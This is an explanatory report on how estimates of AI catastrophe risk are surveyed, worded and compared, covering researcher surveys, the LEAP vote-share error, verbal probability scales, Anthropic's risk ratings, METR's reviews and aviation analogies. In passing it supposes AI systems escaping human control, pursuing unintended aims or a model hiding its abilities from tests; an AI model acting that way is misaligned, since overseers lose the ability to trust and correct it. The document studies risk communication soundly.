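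For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers were randomly assigned to one of two question formats. Those asked how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent put the 50 per cent point 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put it 34 years away. Fixed years had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

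The time horizons on the form may influence people's answers, much as the lightning example did. Someone who has to give three rising probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years may save the highest for 50 years. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with the survey data.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), a conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, provides some evidence on which version to prefer. It reports on 1,147 people who forecast quantities such as the exchange rate of the ruble in both formats. When the probabilities were fixed, accuracy in the first survey had a correlation of 0.58 with accuracy in the last, compared with 0.26 when the values were fixed. The fixed-probability format was therefore better at identifying skilled forecasters. But it also confused some people, who gave impossible answers such as a higher value for the 25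 per cent point than for the 75 per cent point. A format that measures skill consistently may not give the most accurate date for an event decades away, and some older comparisons found that people were better calibrated when the values were fixed.

Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts for the two milestones are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

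| Question | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, probabilities fixed | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task, years fixed | 34 | 2057 |
| Every task, both versions pooled | 24 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both versions pooled | 93 | 2116 |

The difference is a framing effect if respondents understood both questions as describing the same event, which Grace and colleagues do not assume. Respondents may think of tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. In addition, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the hardest job to automate could easily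 lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For anyone whose form stopped at 50 years, a date 93 years away is extrapolated from the curve, so 2116 is a weaker figure than 2047. Both figures are also three years old, and the 2047 date had moved 13 years closer in the 14 months before the survey.

### Four questions about extinction

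Grace and colleagues also asked about catastrophe in several ways. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. They also asked each respondent one of three direct questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

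| What the question asked about | Respondents giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI within 100 years | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, yet slightly more people gave it a probability of at least 10 per cent. Different people answered the two questions, and only 661 saw the one about control, so chance could account for the four-point gap. The gap is still enough to move the median from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, because many people answer in round numbers and the median jumps once more than half of respondents write 10 or more. A claim that begins "half of AI researchers" depends just as much on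 which question is used.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collects sharp criticism of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and objected that some questions made people assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. His objection to the wording is fair, but the table gives little sign that the assumption raised the numbers. More people gave at least 10 per cent on the three direct questions, which did not include it.

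Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face raised the concern that people who are keen to be heard are more likely to answer a survey. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. They found that most groups replied at similar rates, but researchers worried about AI may still have been more likely to respond within every group.

Who chooses to answer can matter more than how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded was 70 per cent. That figure is a conditional probability, and it comes from people who chose to attend an event on the subject.

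Even with one sample and one question, a writer can summarise the answers in several ways. In an earlier survey of Americans that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent. A writer could honestly report either as the typical answer. Among the AI researchers, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent and the mean was 9, because a minority gave very high numbers.

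### A vote share published as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts it surveys repeatedly. The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" over "slow" or "moderate" as the scenario that best matched the world. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The report described the average expert's answer, 23 per cent, as the chance that the world would best match this scenario by 2030.

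Bouchard (2025) revealed the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and compared it with an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Take a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. This panelist doesn't expect the panel to judge perfectly, and thinks that 90 per cent of its members will say "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20 per cent will say so if it isn't. The expected share is then:

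(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

So the panelist should write 36 per cent, although the probability is 23 per cent. Reversing the calculation gives the probability behind a forecast share of 23 per cent. That probability depends on how the panelist expects the others to vote.

| Expected share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share saying "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind a forecast of 23% |
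|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The two numbers are guaranteed to agree only if the panelist expects a unanimous and correct verdict. The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute penalises squared errors, so the best answer is the average outcome, which is 36 per cent in titotal's example. If it penalised the size of the error instead of its square, the same panelist's best answer would be 20 per cent, the share in the more likely case.

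Few people would do this in the middle of a long survey, and the question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. The answers don't show whether most respondents took it as a plain request for a probability. If they did, the sentence that the institute withdrew was closer to their beliefs than the one that replaced it.

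The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose "rapid". Its staff defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and so score every forecast. Karger added that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member, and that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. The need to score forecasts is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answer is still not a probability that progress will be rapid. Titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the institute can score.

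Bouchard originally objected to the baseline. The slowest of the three scenarios already included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents had no lower option. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both could be right, since a set of options can steer answers even when respondents understand it perfectly. Giving some of the panel a different slowest scenario would test whether that happened here.

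### What researchers worry about most

Some social scientists object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how much they differ. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

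This is consistent with a median of 5 per cent for extinction, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 95 per cent chance of flooding elections with misinformation. All of them might name misinformation as their main worry. The share naming existential risk in the open question would then be zero, while the median probability of extinction would still be 5 per cent. A similar pattern appears in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where 86 per cent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern.

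The 3.4 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately. All five categories together come to at most 12 per cent, and less if some answers fell into more than one. But O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about the use of AI, such as malicious use and overuse, into a cluster of nearly 25 per cent. Comparing 25 with 3 exaggerates the difference, because only the 25 is a combined figure.

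The open question is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first, which a government deciding which issues to focus on may reasonably care about. It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the team left the term undefined. The sample is also limited, since only about 5 per cent of the people invited completed the survey.

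### Checking a survey figure

Suppose a draft briefing says that "experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5 per cent". Before the line goes out, someone should check the following:

1. Find the question exactly as respondents saw it. A report's summary is not enough, as the 23 per cent error showed.
2. Work out what the number counts. It may be a probability, a share of people, or a forecast of a share of people.
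3. Look for conditions and deadlines. The researchers' 5 per cent assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and has no end date, while the tournament's 3 per cent from AI specialists runs to 2100 and has no such assumption.
4. See what else was on the form, such as examples, a list of years or a fixed set of scenarios.
5. Compare the number of people invited with the number who answered, and find out how the organisers recruited them.
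6. Check whether the figure is a median, a mean, the most common answer or the share above some cut-off.
7. Look for a second wording of the same question. If the answers differ, give both.

After these checks, the line might read: "In an October 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI eventually outperforms people at every task. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance."

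## Writing a probability down

A briefing can write the same probability as 0.5 per cent, 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000, or describe it as "very unlikely". The three numerical versions are equivalent. The phrase gives less information, and how much less depends on whether the writer and the reader define it the same way.

### One in 200 or 5 in 1,000

People tend to judge a probability as larger when it is written as "1 in X" than when it is written as an equal ratio with a larger numerator. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya on which the risk of malaria was either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000". On a scale from 1 to 7, women who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who read "5 in 1000". The "1 in 200"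 group was also more worried (5.2 against 4.2), though both groups thought malaria about equally severe.

Further experiments suggested that the numerator of 1 caused the effect. People judged a 1-in-12 chance of having a child with Down syndrome to be bigger than a 10-in-120 chance, but they judged 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 to be about the same, and likewise 2 in 5 and 40 in 100. The effect disappeared when the risk was shown as a picture with one icon per person and those affected coloured in, but not when it was described as drawing a red ball from a jar.

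The 1-in-X effect is smaller than it first looked. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues ran five replications for *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), and three found no statistically significant difference. Pooling all 11 comparisons, with 1,131 people, gave a standardised effect size of 0.42. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the 1-in-X version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 62 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no effect. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible.

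The format can also change what people do with real money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave online participants £1 each. Participants could give up 5 pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole pound, which has the same average loss. In one study, 29 per cent chose the lottery when the risk was written as 1 losing ticket in 20, and 46 per cent when it was written as 5 in 100. The gap persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence and vanished at 7 pence. The format seems to affect close decisions, but a clear difference in value can outweigh it.

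These results are hard to reconcile with denominator neglect, the habit that made death rates seem higher per 10,000 people than per 100. In the classic demonstration, people who win by drawing a red jelly bean prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10. Nobody has yet established when each tendency prevails. One difference is that the jelly-bean players see both trays, while readers in the 1-in-X experiments see a single figure. The evidence doesn't support a firm rule, but a lone "1 in 200" will probably alarm readers more than a lone "5 in 1,000", while "5 in 1,000" may seem more alarming when the two appear side by side.

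Most of this research concerns illness or gambling. Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, tested a policy figure on 534 residents of Trento in Italy. Some read that the immigrant share of the population had risen from "1 per 40 inhabitants" to "1 per 15", and others that it had risen from 2.5 to 6.6 per cent. The increase was called high or very high by 76.5 per cent of the first group and 54.1 per cent of the second. Readers may focus on the number that changes, which falls by 25 in the first format (from 40 to 15) but rises by only about 4 in the second.

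Risks written as 1 in X are also hard to compare. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review of research on communicating numbers, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) warn that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. With a common denominator, the risks are about 14 in 10,000 and 20 in 10,000, so it is easy to see that the second is greater. A common denominator also helps with the forecasting tournament's figures for extinction caused by AI. The specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are about 1 in 33 and 1 in 263, or 300 and 38 in 10,000.

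### Percentages and very small risks

A percentage generally makes a risk seem smaller than the equivalent frequency does, according to Schneider and colleagues, so 5 per cent sounds milder than 5 in 100. Readers may not understand frequencies better, though. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, half of the 14 people who discussed the question found frequencies hard to understand, and three said they would have to convert them into percentages. One complained that a scale labelled in frequencies was "just all zeros everywhere".

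Below 1 per cent, frequencies become easier to read than percentages, which then need decimals. A reader can easily miss the difference between 0.14 and 0.014 per cent, but is less likely to confuse 14 in 10,000 with 1.4 in 10,000. Schneider and colleagues generally advise giving both forms, as in "5 per cent, or 5 out of every 100 people".

The advice to write probabilities as frequencies, such as "5 in 100", comes mostly from medicine, where there are 100 people to count. Human extinction would happen only once, and there is no set of 100 civilisations in which to count it. A reader who sees "5 in 100" next to "extinction" may think that 5 per cent of people would die. A frequency can still express a small probability if the sentence makes clear that it is the chance of a single event, as in "a 14 in 10,000 chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100".

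### Words with fixed ranges

Some institutions write probabilities in words and publish the range each word covers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one such scale. The Director of National Intelligence set out another for US intelligence agencies in 2015.

The last column of the table comes from *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025), which asked 149 people in Britain what percentage they thought each of five IPCC phrases meant.

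| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | Readers' median (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not used | 5% (0–95) |
| Almost no chance, remote | not used | 1–5% | not tested |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25% (0–80) |
| About as likely as not; roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% | 50% (2–100) |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 70% (25–100) |
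| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | not tested |
| Virtually certain; almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | 95% (20–100) |

The two scales define ordinary words differently. An event with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 0.5 per cent chance counts as "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The seven American ranges do not overlap and go no lower than 1 per cent, so none of their terms covers that chance.

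The typical reader in Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment came close to the intended meaning of phrases in the middle of the scale, but individuals varied widely, and one took "likely" to mean 25 per cent. The typical reader also took "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5 per cent, five times the top of the IPCC's range, which suggests that words can mislead readers about the probability of rare disasters.

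Bodenberger and Thommes then tested whether words change decisions. They offered people lottery tickets that paid £2 if they won and asked for the lowest price they would sell at. Some saw the chance of winning in words, while a separate group of 51 saw it in numbers. At a 75 per cent chance, people who saw the number asked for 154 pence on average and those who read "likely" asked for 140. The gap grew to 23 pence when the analysis included only readers who had translated "likely" roughly as intended and adjusted for differences such as age. So vagueness itself seems to put people off, even when they guess the number roughly right.

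When the chance of winning was low, describing it in words or numbers made no clear difference to how people priced the tickets, and they asked for far too much either way. For a 1 per cent chance of winning £2, worth 2 pence on average, both groups asked for about 75 pence. Writing "1 per cent" instead of "exceptionally unlikely" makes a claim checkable, but it may not lead readers to treat the chance as small. These tickets offered a gain, and people may respond differently to a possible loss.

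Publishing the scale in a footnote only partly solves the problem. Schneider and colleagues describe an international evaluation of the IPCC scale, which found that people interpreted the words more accurately when the numbers stood next to them every time than when they had to consult a separate table. Repeating a phrase like "unlikely (less than 33 per cent)" throughout a report is clumsy, but it helps readers more than a footnote does.

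### What rounding to words costs

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much information a forecast loses when a word replaces its percentage. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015, and rounded each one to the middle of the range that a word would cover. They then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts, using a score based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened.

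| Rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven US intelligence phrases (2015) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels, such as "we judge" that something is or isn't so | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters lose the most accuracy from rounding because they often give probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, which rounding moves furthest. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it doesn't happen. The squared error is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. If forecasts are rounded to only two levels, this one becomes 25 per cent and its error becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as large. Averages of such ratios can look extreme, but the median increase in error for superforecasters at two levels was still 142 per cent.

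Most forecasters lose little accuracy by using seven well-defined phrases, which is a fair defence of the American scale. But the forecasts concerned events that were on average 76 days away, and the analysts counted a forecast of 0 per cent as "remote". Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are often so low that the scale has few or no words for them. The AI specialists' 3 per cent is "remote", and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below the scale's lowest range, as is 1 in 30 million.

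### "Low" and "high" in documents about AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk of catastrophe in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions as "very low but not negligible". In April it described the risk as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. By August it rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

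Readers can tell from the sequence that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by how much. The words would fit a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

"Low" may also describe something other than a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by how bad it would be, so it can be low because the event is rare or because the damage is slight. "Very unlikely" describes only the chance.

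A reader using the American intelligence scale would take "very unlikely" to mean between 5 and 20 per cent. Anthropic adds that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means a 60 per cent chance of stopping the harm, and a badly misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe unless stopped, then the bottom of the American range gives 5% × 40% = 2%, or 1 in 50. Reading "very unlikely" as 1 in 1,000 instead gives 1 in 2,500. Both calculations are plausible readings of the wording, but few people would call both results "low".

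The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

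Those two judgments are compatible, because a probability is different from the confidence behind it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent and be highly confident in that estimate. METR's reviewers, by contrast, gave a low estimate on weak grounds. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" is true, but it omits how weak those grounds were.

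METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the models had crossed that threshold.

The word "high" can also suggest very different probabilities. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. One listener might take this to mean 70 per cent and another 10 per cent. Whether a probability counts as high depends on the stakes. A 2 per cent chance of rain is low, but a 2 per cent chance that a plane will crash is alarmingly high.

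Christiano's "high" and Anthropic's "low" also describe different things. Anthropic was rating its own models as they stood in July, while Christiano's three-year period includes models nobody has built yet, so someone could accept both statements without contradiction. Presenting them as a disagreement between experts would require a number, an event and a period for each.

### Reasons to leave the number out

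An author may decline to give a number because there is no good way to get one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not agreed on a way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. A figure such as 0.3 per cent would suggest a calculation that nobody has made. The US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal scale on the same grounds in 2007, explaining that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The survey in the previous section gives some support to this concern, because a different form cut people's estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

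Bodenberger and Thommes cite research showing that speakers also prefer words partly because vague words are hard to prove wrong, which protects their credibility after a bad forecast. Their audiences tend to prefer numbers. In the COVID-19 research, most of the 500 people surveyed wanted a doctor to give them their risk of dying as a precise number rather than as "low", "medium" or "high".

Authors have the least reason to leave out a probability when they have already estimated one. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

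Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary forecasters can make finer distinctions than official vocabularies allow, but their forecasters answered questions that events soon settled. Nobody gets that kind of practice with AI catastrophe. A range is often a reasonable compromise, with a sentence on the evidence behind it. For example, "We think the chance is below 1 in 100, but our tests might miss a model that hides its abilities" commits the author to an upper limit without false precision.

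### Ten per cent by when?

A probability also needs a time period. The guide *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the second leaves out both the group of people and the time period. "A 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe" also leaves out who would be affected and over what period, both of which matter to anyone planning a budget.

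If the risk is the same every year, a formula converts the chance over a whole period into a chance per year. Call the total chance P, the number of years T and the yearly chance p. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself T times, so:

(1 − p)^T = 1 − P, which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The period from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is 74 years. A 10 per cent chance over that period is equivalent to a constant annual probability of p = 1 − 0.9^(1/74), or about 0.14 per cent.

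| Total chance | Period | Yearly chance, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 years | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% (1 in 95) |
| 10% | 3 years | 3.5% (1 in 29) |

Dividing 10 per cent by 74 gives 0.135 per cent a year, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. For a 90 per cent chance over 74 years, division gives 1.2 per cent a year, while the formula gives 3.1 per cent.

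The yearly figure, "1 in 700 a year", describes AI risk well only if each year is about as dangerous as the next. Many people who worry about AI instead expect the danger to peak when AI systems first become capable of escaping human control. The yearly figure still appeals to people because safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors also use rates.

Suppose the whole 10 per cent risk falls between 2028 and 2032. The risk is then about 2.1 per cent, or 1 in 48, in each of those years and zero in all others. A legislator who assumed a constant 1 in 700 per year would put the chance of catastrophe over those five years at 0.7 per cent instead of 10 per cent. After 2032, the constant rate would overstate the risk, which would be zero.

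The 10 per cent may not come from yearly risks. Someone might think that humanity will build one decisive system, at an unknown date, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it will turn out hostile. Spreading that single risk over 74 years produces a number that describes no actual year. Other estimates cannot go into the formula because they have no end date. For example, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, but the question they answered gave no value for T.

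A writer who has only the total probability for a period should give it with its end date and leave out the yearly rate. If the source gives the time when the danger is greatest, the writer should include that in the same sentence, as in "a 10 per cent chance by 2100, nearly all of it before 2035".

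## Comparing AI risk with everyday risks

A probability is hard to judge alone, so writers on AI often compare it with a familiar danger, most often a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it those odds. They then reported that in 2022 half of more than 700 surveyed researchers had put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, at 10 per cent or more.

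The plane comparison appeared again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving similar odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. A reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), used the example of a ticket on a plane with a "10%-plus" chance of crashing.

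### Half of which researchers?

The "half" in the 2023 essay comes from 162 people. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 per cent) replied. It asked only random subsets of them directly about extinction. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. Another gave 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, although that is a narrower event.

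In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted the answers and called the claim false. The broader question had 149 answers and the narrower one 162. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out that only 81 people, exactly half of 162, gave 10 per cent or more. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, a speaker attributed the result to "50% of AI researchers", a group Weiss-Blatt puts in the hundreds of thousands.

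The small sample matters less than it seems to because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so 162 people can represent all 738 respondents with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. On a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, 48 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. "Half of respondents" is therefore roughly right, but "half of over 700" has the wrong denominator for the question the essay describes.

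It is harder to know whether the respondents represent the 83 per cent who did not reply. Weiss-Blatt notes that AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that the invitations did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. Worried volunteers therefore probably did not produce the result. Grace also points out that in 2023 nearly everyone answered some version of a direct extinction question. This defence is weaker for 2022, when the two direct questions together reached only 311 of the 738 respondents.

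The essay also leaves out what the other engineers think. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the spread of answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes. If the plane's engineers had answered in the same way, then out of every 100:

- 25 would say there was no chance of a crash.
- 27 would give a chance above zero but below 10 per cent.
- 39 would give a chance of at least 10 but below 50 per cent.
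- 9 would give a chance of 50 per cent or more.

The shorter version exaggerates how much the researchers know, but not the danger they reported, since their average would be 14 per cent. Aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, while the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

### Five Dreamliners a day

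The University of Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel compares AI with flying in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The article reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It puts the risk from AI at at least 4,000 times that of flying, and at 30,000 times based on AI experts' estimates. It likens the risk to five Dreamliners, large Boeing passenger jets, crashing every day.

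The article gives three inputs: about 150 airline deaths a year, a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, and a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The two aviation figures fit together, since 150 deaths at 1 in 30 million implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. The article does not show how it gets from these inputs to 4,000, but the multiple can be run backwards:

- 4,000 × 150 = 600,000 deaths a year.
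- 600,000 ÷ 365 days ÷ 5 planes = about 330 people per plane, which is a full large Dreamliner.
- 600,000 × 75 years, from 2026 to 2100 = 45 million deaths.

These are expected deaths, meaning the chance of an event multiplied by its death toll. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance would mean 164 million expected deaths by 2100, and the multiple would be about 14,600. For the multiple to be 4,000, the average catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people.

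The 2 and 12 per cent figures match those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Combining them with the tournament's extinction figures gives results close to both of Noetel's multiples. This reconstruction assumes that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

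| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser AI catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 320 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 590,000 | 4.3 million |
| Multiple of 150 airline deaths | about 4,000 | about 28,000 |

The baseline of 150 airline deaths is an average, and deaths vary widely from year to year. The crash of an Air India Dreamliner in June 2025 killed 260 people by itself. The same AI estimate is 2,300 times as high as a baseline of 260 deaths.

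### The same estimate in micromorts

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. If AI is expected to cause 600,000 deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, the average risk is 73 micromorts per person per year. Those deaths would be about 1 per cent of the roughly 62 million from all causes each year. The same risk could also be described as equal to taking 2,200 flights a year, or six a day, if the chance of dying on each flight is 1 in 30 million.

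"Six flights a day" and "five crashes a day" restate the same estimate, but a reader could easily think the second describes a far more dangerous world. Five crashes a day is the total for the whole planet, and six flights a day is one person's share of it.

The choice of baseline can make the same estimate of AI deaths look large or small. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so a writer who wanted to calm readers could say that expected deaths from AI are half of those on the roads. That would be as accurate as the comparison with aviation, which is an unusually strict baseline because flying is one of the safest ways to travel. Noetel has a reason to use aviation because the survey asked Australians about it. A general briefing with room for only one baseline would need its own reason to choose aviation.

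### One catastrophe and a stream of crashes

Calculating expected deaths per day spreads a single possible disaster evenly over 75 years. On the 2 per cent estimate, the most likely number of deaths from an AI catastrophe by 2100 is zero, with a small chance of billions. By contrast, "five Dreamliners a day" describes about 1,650 certain deaths every day.

The two situations call for different responses. Airlines would ground the Dreamliner within days, and investigators would have wreckage to study, whereas an AI catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would also hardly help anyone tell a total risk to 2100 of 2 per cent from one of 12 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, the formula in the previous section gives a 99.7 per cent chance of ten such years at the lower estimate and a 98.3 per cent chance at the higher one. But ten years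 of flights would settle a dispute about the crash rate.

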